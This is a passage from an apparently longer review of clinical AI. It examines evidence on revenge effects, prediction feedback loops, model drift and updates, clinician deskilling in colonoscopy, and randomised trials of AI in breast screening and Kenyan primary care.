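- the increase came about through people's use of the tool, and not through sicker patients or a staff shortage in the same months;
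- patients did worse overall than they would have done under a credible alternative, such as the old procedure or a simpler tool.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis, and staff without software treat 70 of them in time. The hospital then installs a program that flags 60 of the 100. If staff had been equally good at recognising both groups, they would previously have treated 42 of these 60 in time and 28 of the other 40. The program could have either of these results:

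| Patients treated in time | Without software | With software, moderate reliance | With software, heavy reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 flagged patients | 42 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 unflagged patients | 28 | 24 | 15 |
| Total | 70 | 74 | 65 |

In both cases, unflagged patients do worse because staff take the missing alert as reassurance. Only heavy reliance produces a revenge effect, where five fewer patients are treated in time. With moderate reliance, the program harms some patients but helps more. The hospital should then keep it while trying to protect unflagged patients.

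None of the main cases clearly meets all three conditions:

| Case | Same harm | Through use of the tool | Worse than the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koppel's ordering system | Yes, medication errors | Yes, according to staff | Not measured |
| Ordering in Pittsburgh | Yes, deaths | Plausible, but other changes came at the same time | Uncertain, with no concurrent comparison group |
| Disposable tonsil instruments | Only if the aim was safer surgery in general | Yes | Yes, according to Prineas |
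| Alberdi's marking software for mammograms | Yes, missed cancers | Probably, on unmarked films | No significant overall change in an earlier trial |

The hospital could have settled the Pittsburgh question only by introducing the system ward by ward, in random order, and comparing deaths on those wards with deaths on the wards still using paper. A few months might still not have been enough. Researchers would need about 2,700 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mortality from 2.8% to 4.2%, and more if they randomised whole wards.

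## How a deployed model changes care, data and skill

A model keeps changing a hospital after staff have got used to it. Its alarms lead doctors to order tests and treatments, which alter the records that developers later use to retrain the model. Doctors who work with it every day may also become worse at working without it. These changes are easy to confuse. For example, if fewer flagged patients deteriorate this year than last, care could have improved or the model could have become less accurate.

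Many hospitals keep no record that would show how a deployed model changes care. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose MedLog, a standard format for logging each time a model runs. An entry lists the model's version, the data it received, its output and, where possible, what happened to the patient. One of the four pilots was in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern, which uses a model called BEACON to warn of circulatory and respiratory failure. The pilot logged 223,840 entries over 114 days and 212 admissions.

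### Tests that follow an alarm

Noori and colleagues used the log to see how often staff measured lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Staff measured it within four hours of 74% of circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods without an alarm. If the alarms caused the whole difference, about one alarm in seven led to a test that staff would not otherwise have ordered in that time.

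The team acknowledges that the alarms may not have caused doctors to order the tests. A drop in a patient's blood pressure can both set off the alarm and worry the doctor, who would then have ordered the test anyway. A fair comparison would need periods in which the model's output crossed the alarm threshold but nobody received the alarm.

The Bern unit may have such periods. In the unit's log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors are at the bedside anyway, so the team stopped sending those alarms to physicians. Comparing first-hour testing before and after that change would show whether the alarms had prompted any tests. But staff test nearly every new patient, so the result might be little help in judging how an alarm on the third day affects testing.

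An extra lactate test is cheap and may reveal shock early. Whether it helps depends on what the doctor does with the result, which a count of tests does not measure.

### CT scans for a suspected collapsed lung

Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, expected AI to reassure doctors and so reduce unnecessary CT scans. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. A small one is easy to miss on an X-ray, but a CT scan shows whether one is present.

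In an online survey, 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye each judged 20 chest X-rays, first without AI and then with the AI's marks. Ten of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax. The researchers had chosen only X-rays that the AI read correctly.

The share of responses requesting a CT rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The increase was 31.6 percentage points for films with a pneumothorax and 5.7 points for films without one. On the five films where the pneumothorax was hard to see, doctors initially answered "no" 339 times, then asked for a CT in 211 of these cases (62%) after seeing the mark. Cırıl and colleagues conclude that the AI redirected CT use instead of reducing it. However, their survey measured what doctors said they would order, not what they ordered in practice.

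Much of the increase may come from the wording of the questions. The first question asked whether the film showed a pneumothorax, and a doctor counted as wanting a CT only if she chose "not sure, I would order further imaging". A doctor who answered "yes" but also wanted a CT to see how large the pneumothorax was could say so only at the second question, which asked about CT directly. In 30% of cases the two answers contradicted each other. Without those cases, the share wanting a CT rose only from 11.5% to 16.7%, and for films without a pneumothorax the increase was 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

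The difference between 5.7 and 0.3 points would matter a lot in a real emergency department, where far fewer than half of the films show a pneumothorax. If 20 of 1,000 films showed one, then at the rates from the full survey the AI would add about six CT scans among those 20 patients and 56 among the other 980. Nine in ten of the added scans would find no pneumothorax. An increase of 0.3 points would add only three scans among the 980. A real product would also mark some healthy films by mistake, an error the survey left out.

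At the end of the survey, 80.5% of these doctors said that AI could reduce unnecessary CT scans. A hospital that bought the software because of such opinions might end up doing more CT scans than before. That would not be a revenge effect by the previous section's strict standard if the extra scans found enough dangerous cases to leave patients better off.

### When good treatment makes a model look bad

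Successful treatment can make an accurate model look inaccurate. Suppose that a model flags 100 ward patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate with usual care, so its positive predictive value is 40%. Staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of the deteriorations. Only 20 of the 100 now deteriorate, so the observed positive predictive value is 20%. An auditor would conclude that the model had got much worse, although it picked out the same patients as before. If treatment had prevented every deterioration, the observed value would have been zero.

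The damage comes with retraining. In the new records, patients of this kind deteriorate 20% of the time, and the retrained model assigns them a risk of 20%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 30%, staff no longer receive alerts about them:

| | Risk the model assigns | Alert | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | Yes | 20 of 100 |
| After retraining on those patients | 20% | No | 40 of 100 |
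| After retraining again | 40% | Yes | 20 of 100 |

No figure in the second column can be right, because the predicted risk determines whether the patient gets the additional treatment. Patients with a predicted risk above 30% are treated, so their actual risk falls below the prediction, while patients with a predicted risk below 30% go without the treatment, so their actual risk is higher than predicted. Staff need to know a patient's risk without the additional treatment, but the hospital stops collecting that information once it treats everyone the model flags.

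Real models would rarely swing back and forth like this, because developers usually mix old and new records and staff do not act on every alert. With equal numbers of old and new records, the retrained model would estimate these patients' risk at 30%. This underestimate would be harder to notice than a sudden absence of alerts.

A prediction can prompt care that prevents the predicted outcome. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call this a self-negating feedback loop in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works on predictions that alter what they predict. Their example is a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. A high score prompts a follow-up visit, the visit prevents the return, and the model appears to have been wrong.

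They also give a formula for judging a model by the data that arise after people start to use it. It is called performative risk:

PR(*θ*) = average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) over patients *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the model's settings and *ℓ* for the penalty for its error on one patient. *D*(*θ*) is the patient population once the hospital uses the model with those settings. Developers usually average the penalty over a fixed set of past patients, as if the model did not affect future ones.

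### When a forecast brings about the outcome

A prediction can also be self-fulfilling. Fybish and Susnjak describe a model that predicts whether a patient will die. If it gives a high probability of death, the clinical team may replace life-saving treatment with comfort care, and the patient dies. A self-negating prediction instead leads the team to provide more care.

The effect on the statistics is also reversed. In this invented comparison, each model flags 100 patients:

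| | Deterioration model | Mortality model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with the predicted outcome under usual care | 40 | 60 |
| How staff respond | Treat early | Withdraw treatment early |
| Flagged patients with the predicted outcome after the response | 20 | 90 |
| Change in positive predictive value | Falls from 40% to 20% | Rises from 60% to 90% |
| Effect on patients | 20 fewer deteriorate | 30 more die |

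A hospital that monitored only accuracy would replace the first model and keep the second. Retraining the second model would make it worse, because the new records would seem to confirm that 90% of such patients die, and doctors would have even less reason to continue treatment.

Performative risk does not solve this problem. If doctors withdrew treatment from every patient the model predicted would die, and all of them died, the model's error among those patients would be zero. The formula accounts for the model's influence on patients but does not measure whether they benefit.

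Withdrawing treatment is not always a mistake, since some of the 30 additional patients who died might have survived only with a disability they had said they would not accept. The harm occurs when a doctor treats the forecast as independent evidence even though it partly reflects earlier decisions to stop treating similar patients.

An alert can also change the recorded outcome without changing the patient's condition. When Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model, they identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics. Suppose 15 of 100 flagged patients have sepsis, and the alert prompts a cautious doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for ten of the others, who are ill for different reasons. If those ten also meet the rest of the definition, the records show 25 cases, and the model's positive predictive value appears to be 25% instead of 15%.

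Early treatment lowers the observed value and additional orders raise it, so a stable value could result from two large effects that cancel out. One way to separate them is to run the model without showing anyone its scores, as Dutta and colleagues did in Boston. A hospital can do this before it switches alerts on, but doing it afterwards means withholding alerts about some patients who might need them.

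### Drift from inside and outside the hospital

Drift is developers' term for any change over time in the data a model receives or in what those data mean. Some drift has causes unrelated to the model, such as extreme weather. At the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, Noori and colleagues logged almost three million predictions that an Epic model made about whether patients would miss appointments. During heatwaves, storms and floods, the share of missed appointments rose by an average of about 5.5 percentage points, and the model's ranking score, already weak at about 0.65, fell by up to 0.08.

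Other drift comes from using the model, and Fybish and Susnjak distinguish two forms. In a covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but the link between symptoms and outcome stays the same. This could happen if triage software changed where ambulances took people. In a concept shift, that link changes, as it does when treatment prevents the deterioration that used to follow a fast heart rate.

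Whether a hospital should retrain a model on recent patients depends on why its accuracy has declined. Retraining is a sensible remedy if the hospital's population has aged. But if the model's own alerts have changed the outcomes, retraining causes it to class dangerous cases as safe. A chart of declining accuracy looks the same in both situations.

Records can sometimes rule out one explanation for a model's errors. The Mount Sinai model generally predicted too many missed appointments. Staff phone calls might have prompted some patients to attend, but they cannot account for most of the error. The model overestimated the rate of missed appointments by about 10 percentage points both for patients whom staff had called and for those they had not.

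### Scores that fall when nobody orders a test

BEACON's scores depend partly on how recently staff have tested the patient. Noori and colleagues examined log entries from the eight hours before a circulatory failure, when the score should have been high. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

This is probably because doctors test patients they are worried about. In past records, recent tests were associated with danger and long gaps with recovery, and the model uses that pattern. A nurse who sees the score fall may think the patient is improving when the laboratory data have only become old.

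BEACON's developers had anticipated this problem and tested for it before deployment by simulating patients with evenly spaced measurements. They found only a minor effect, but they had left out the times when lactate or arterial blood pressure was missing, which is when data go stale.

The low average score among patients who later deteriorated shows that the model gives little warning for patients whom staff have stopped testing, and those patients most need a second check. The predicted risks may still have been accurate, because patients without a recent test may have been safer as a group. If only one in 100 of them went on to have a circulatory failure, a score of 0.01 was accurate for the group, even though the patient who had the failure also had a low score.

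Testing and scoring could also reinforce each other. After an alarm, staff are more likely to measure lactate, and if the patient is ill, the new result makes a high score more likely. After a low score, staff may wait longer before the next test, and the score then falls further. No one has shown that this feedback loop occurred in Bern, but both halves of it appear in the log.

### Updates that move patients down a list

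Hospitals also change their models on purpose, and an update may make a model more accurate overall but still put some patients at a disadvantage. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated an update that added blood test results to a model for emergency departments. They used 78,475 past visits to one hospital and made each prediction three hours after arrival, when some patients had no results yet.

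The model ranked patients by how likely they were to need admission, and the top 20% went on an alert list. When the researchers retrained the old model on more patients without adding blood tests, the list included 18.8% of the admitted patients who had no blood results. After an update that added blood tests, it included 4.2%. At a second hospital, the figures were 22.6% and 4.9%. At both hospitals, the updated list included more admitted patients overall, so a hospital that checked only overall performance would have approved the update.

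Most of these patients dropped off the list because its length was fixed and abnormal blood results gave other patients higher scores. The model could also use missing results as a sign of health, because sicker patients were more likely to have had blood taken.

Updating a simple model can even reverse the order of two patients when neither has any new data. Suppose the old model gives 3 points for a fast heart rate and 2 for being over 70. Lactate carries much of the same information as heart rate, so when developers add it, the best weight for heart rate drops to 1. Under the old model, a young patient with a fast heart rate ranked above a patient over 70 with a normal one, by 3 points to 2. After the update, the young patient ranks below the older one, by 1 point to 2.

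Siddappa and colleagues proved that in a linear model, which adds up weighted measurements as in this example, such reversals can happen only if the weights on the old data change. When they added random numbers instead of blood results, patients without results kept their places on the alert list, so the loss depended on the new data being useful.

They tried several ways of protecting these patients, and those that preserved the patients' order relative to each other helped little. Setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without blood results, so that the second group kept its previous share of the list, was simpler and worked better. This reversed most or all of the loss with almost no harm to the others.

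The harm could be smaller in a real department than in the simulation, because a nurse who sees that a patient is very ill will not wait for an alert. It could also be larger if staff use the list to decide whom to see first, because a patient without results then waits longer to have blood taken and so remains without results.

### Unaided colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI can change clinicians themselves comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a flexible camera. During the examination, AI software marks possible polyps (small growths on the bowel wall) on the screen. The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer.

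Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after.

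The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

Other things changed during those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried as a result, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect, but the reason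 for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

On days with AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. AI usually raises detection (see the next section), so something may have lowered detection on days both with and without AI. Possible causes include haste, a different mix of patients and a general loss of vigilance among the doctors.

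Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, trials in which the same doctors alternate between working with and without AI will overstate its benefit, because the doctors' unaided performance will already have declined.

The fall was statistically significant, but its size is less certain. With 795 and 648 examinations in the two periods, the difference had to be about 4.5 points to count as significant. If the true fall were 3 points, a study of this size would usually miss it, and any significant fall it found would be exaggerated by chance. Reliably detecting a 3-point fall would take about 3,400 examinations in each period.

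### Lost ability or lost attention

The title of the Polish paper uses the term deskilling, which means the loss of unaided ability through regular work with an aid. But the 19 doctors averaged only about 39 examinations each with AI in the period analysed, plus some of the first 100 at each centre, which the researchers excluded. It would be surprising if so few examinations erased an ability built over decades.

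A change in attention seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. They cite an experiment in which people who read mammograms found less when they expected AI support, and another in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the software was running. A doctor used to glancing at the middle of the screen and waiting for a box to appear might keep that habit when the software is off.

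A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the doctor had become less attentive or less skilled, but a habit of inattention should be easier for the hospital to correct than a lost ability. Telling doctors clearly that the software is off might be enough to correct the habit, whereas regaining the ability would require practice.

### Unaided colonoscopy in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, planned in advance, in which 13 Norwegian doctors performed colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, with AI, and after the researchers had taken it away. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. The doctors performed 3,274 of the study's 5,013 examinations without AI, in the first and last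 phases.

The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Overall, these made up 29.7% of examinations before AI was introduced and 30.0% after it was removed. Among the experienced doctors, the share fell from 28.3% to 27.2%. Three of them found fewer polyps than before, and three found more.

Among the less experienced doctors, the raw detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because the better performers did a larger share of the examinations. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates performed 299 of the group's 678 examinations in the first phase but only 56 of 476 in the last. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost unchanged, at 1.03 times the original (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

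### Comparing the two studies

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Unaided examinations | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| When the later ones took place | While doctors used AI on other days | After AI had gone |
| What counted as a success | An adenoma of any size, or a cancer | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Result | 28.4% to 22.4% | 29.7% to 30.0% |
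| Odds ratio, experienced doctors (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other, although only one found a significant fall. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so a decline as large as the central Polish estimate is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors found less after using AI. A rough test of the difference between the two studies' odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07, so chance could explain the difference.

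Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect of AI is temporary. The experienced doctors in their study did their last set of examinations an average of about four months after the ones with AI, which would have given old habits time to return. The Polish doctors, by contrast, went back and forth between working with and without AI. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both papers, so they don't come from rival groups.

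The choice of measure could matter as much. If doctors who are used to AI miss mainly tiny adenomas, the Polish study would detect the loss but the Norwegian one would not, because it ignored polyps under 5 mm. The Polish data offer some support for this. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. But doctors found only about 90 advanced adenomas across both periods, too few to rule out a substantial change. The Norwegian doctors estimated polyp size by eye, so any who tended to call a 4 mm polyp 5 mm would appear to find more.

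A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed doctors at one centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Pedersen and colleagues reported that detection without AI did not decline, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But ordinary gains from practice could have masked a loss caused by AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* calls the Polish result an early signal and the only direct evidence on lost skill that its search in July and August 2026 found. The Norwegian study had already come out in June, so the review gives a more one-sided picture than the published evidence supports.

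A better test would randomly assign experienced doctors to start with or without AI, swap them after several months, and check their unaided detection at fixed intervals during and after each period. Budzyń and colleagues call for this type of trial, a randomised crossover. The trial would need thousands of examinations, since either study on its own could easily have missed a fall of 3 points.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

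A trainee who has always worked with AI may never develop the unaided skill that her older colleagues risk losing. Detecting this requires comparing her with similar trainees who learned without AI. Suppose a beginner finds adenomas in 20% of unaided examinations and would reach 30% after two years of ordinary training. If she trains with AI and reaches only 22% unaided, a before-and-after study would show a small improvement and miss the 8-point shortfall.

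AI raised the detection of polyps by less experienced Norwegian doctors from 31.9% to 39.5% while they were using it. The researchers had hoped that the gain would last, but the doctors' unaided performance stayed about the same over an average of 17 months. The AI's marks therefore seem to have helped them without teaching them what to look for. The lack of change could mean that AI did no harm, or that it replaced practice that would have improved their skills.

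Pedersen and colleagues cite two earlier studies of how trainees learn to detect adenomas. In one, detection stayed the same after the first 300 colonoscopies, so the Norwegian doctors may have had little left to learn. In the other, trainees needed about 325 examinations of men and 539 of women to detect adenomas adequately, in which case some of the Norwegians would still have been learning. The Norwegian study had no group that trained without AI over the same 17 months, and three of its seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

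Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) made the more relevant comparison in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. They looked back at the independent work of six doctors, some trained in colonoscopy with AI and some without, and concluded that training with AI improved the quality of later examinations. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI kept trainees from developing skills. AI could plausibly teach beginners by repeatedly pointing out polyps they had missed, as a supervisor would.

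With only six doctors, one talented or careless person could determine the result, and the researchers did not randomly assign the doctors to a form of training. Trainees who learned with AI may also have started later, with newer cameras or better supervision. A convincing study would randomly assign many beginners to train with or without AI, then test all of them without it at the end of their training.

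Colonoscopy may also be a favourable case for learning with AI. When the software marks a polyp, the trainee can immediately look at it and compare it with the normal tissue around it. A junior doctor who receives a finished diagnosis from an LLM sees the answer without working out which question to ask the patient next. The colonoscopy studies cannot show whether she would learn to choose those questions by reading the model's reasons.

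## Results from trials in real care

In most experiments on wrong advice, doctors judged old films or written cases, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Researchers have run far fewer trials that randomly assign real patients, or the clinicians who treat them, to care with or without AI. These trials can show whether patients do better or worse overall, but they rarely record what the clinician would have decided alone, so they are less useful for finding out how often clinicians give up a correct judgement.

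### Breast screening in Sweden

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in a mammography screening programme, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The researchers assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped radiologists look for cancers, so they had its output when deciding whether to recall a woman.

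The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates and reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

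| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the fall in interval cancers was not. The team set out to show only that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true rate could be up to 18% higher, or about 17 more interval cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group.

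This is good evidence against a large net harm from AI in a programme like Sweden's, especially since most mammograms in the AI group had only one human reader. But it does not rule out automation bias. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* gives three possible reasons for an interval cancer: the tumour grew quickly after screening, the radiologist missed it, or mammography could not show it. If a woman in the AI group had a score of 4 and later developed cancer, the low score might have reassured the radiologist, or the cancer might have been missed because there was no second reader. The trial changed both the software and the number of readers, so it cannot separate these effects.

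Many interval cancers would fall into this group. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions of an AI model on Norwegian screening data. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers and 44.5% of the interval cancers, so the update mainly improved the model on cancers that radiologists were already finding.

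A better test would use the same software and number of readers in both groups, but hide the software's output from one group until its readers had decided. ScreenTrustCAD, another breast screening study, used part of this design. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the mammogram went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. The AI could therefore influence the meeting but not the initial readings.

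### More cancers found, but few interval cancers avoided

Finding more cancers helps patients only if earlier treatment improves their outcomes. In MASAI, radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer women per 1,000 developed interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. That is about one fewer interval cancer for every seven additional cancers found. Many of the other six would probably have been found at a later screening. Finding them early may still have made treatment easier, but some may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

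The increase in sensitivity is also less impressive than it looks, because about two thirds of it reflects additional detection alone. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If AI had raised detection to 6.4 per 1,000 without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%.

The position paper argues that the additional cancers suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm), because they were mostly small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is weak evidence, because a slow-growing cancer that would never have threatened the woman's life may also be small and confined to the breast. The results for interval cancers are more encouraging. With AI, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 without it, and 38 were larger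 or more advanced tumours, compared with 48. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes that interval cancers tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening, so preventing even a few matters. But Gommers and colleagues reported these differences descriptively, and only much longer follow-up could show whether fewer women die.

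### Colonoscopy with and without marks

Trials of AI-aided colonoscopy compare examinations in which the doctor sees the software's marks during the procedure with ordinary colonoscopies. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a 2024 analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues that pooled 44 randomised trials. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. They found an average of 0.98 adenomas per examination with AI and 0.78 without it.

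The benefit varies by product and setting. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, an analysis of 48 trials with 38,986 patients, estimated relative increases in detection of 15%, 18% and 26% for three widely tested systems. But in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, experienced doctors at seven hospitals found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with AI and 37.7% without it. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 1,356 people in Taiwan whose doctors already had high detection rates. AI-assisted colonoscopy was no worse than ordinary colonoscopy, but detection rose significantly only in an exploratory subgroup of people with a positive stool test. Most of that increase came from very small adenomas,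 and the increase led to more frequent follow-up examinations.

Some of the pooled trials came close to testing for omission errors. In a tandem trial, the doctor examines the bowel twice in succession, and an adenoma found only the second time counts as missed. AI reduced the miss rate from 35.3% to 16.1%. If doctors had stopped checking areas that the AI had not marked, the second examination should have found more missed adenomas, unless the doctors overlooked the same ones both times.

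But the overall miss rate can fall even if AI makes doctors miss more of the unmarked adenomas. Suppose that a group of patients has 100 adenomas, of which the software marks 80. Without AI, the doctor finds 65 of the 100, at the same rate for those the software would and would not have marked:

| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80 adenomas the software marks | 52 | 78 |
| 20 adenomas it does not mark | 13 | 6 |
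| Total | 65 | 84 |

These totals roughly match the measured miss rates. The doctor finds 19 more adenomas with AI but misses seven that she would have found without it. A trial could detect such misses by running the software in the background during the control examinations and comparing how often doctors in each group found the adenomas it failed to mark.

The trials also provide evidence of unnecessary treatment. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, doctors using AI remove about 11% to 39% more non-neoplastic polyps, which are growths that do not turn into cancer. Some of these removals are probably commission errors, in which the doctor removes a polyp she would have left alone if the AI had not marked it. In other cases, the AI may have helped her notice a polyp that she would have removed whenever she saw it. Every removal carries a small risk for the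 patient, and the laboratory has to examine the tissue.

The same review notes that no randomised trial has shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. Patients of doctors who find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, but this does not mean that AI will have the same effect. A doctor who finds many adenomas without AI may also inspect the bowel more patiently and remove polyps more completely. AI raises her detection rate largely by adding tiny adenomas, few of which would have become cancer, and its effect on advanced adenomas is smaller or inconsistent. (The possible loss of unaided skill, covered in the previous section, would be an additional cost.)

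### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. She credits an AI tool with helping her recognise a problem she would have missed "on any other day". She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. The account illustrates how AI can help clinicians recognise a problem, but one case cannot show how often this happens.

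*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of the AI Consult tool at 16 clinics in 2025. The researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often work without a senior colleague. As an officer typed a patient's details into the electronic record, OpenAI's GPT-4o automatically checked them. The tool displayed green for no problem, yellow for a minor one or red for a critical one, along with written advice. The officers therefore saw the advice after entering at least some of their own findings or plans.

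The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

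The adjustment reverses the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, treated 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

| | Treatment failures with AI | Treatment failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
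| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

In a hypothetical example with two clinics, AI helps patients in both but looks harmful overall because it is used mostly for the sicker group. In the real trial, the estimated effect of AI was beneficial in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence of a consistent benefit than 14 independent estimates would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

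The trial was large enough to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller one. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI leads to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

### Better records and unchanged outcomes

Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans higher when officers had AI. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the plan. But the officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so part of the improvement may be in how the notes were written rather than in the officers' reasoning. Several measures that depend less on the wording of the notes did not clearly improve, including antibiotic prescribing for fever and the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition.

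Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports that, in an earlier study in the same network, AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13% over nearly 40,000 visits. These results are compatible with the trial's, because many patients in primary care recover even if they receive the wrong treatment. If officers made treatment errors in 100 of 1,000 visits, and one in ten of these errors led to treatment failure within two weeks, reducing errors by 13% would prevent only about one failure per 1,000 visits, far too few for the trial to detect. Some benefits, such as better control of blood pressure, would also take longer than two weeks to appear.

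The trial provides more evidence of under-use than of automation bias. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified in only 284 cases. However, the panel saw only the record, and officers may have had good but unrecorded reasons for ignoring the advice.

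Only 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, too few to estimate precisely how often officers follow bad advice. If they had followed half of the 42, the true rate could be from about 35% to 65%. The review of red alerts also could not detect omission errors, in which GPT-4o wrongly displayed green and the officer stopped looking for a problem.

### The analysis of 52 studies

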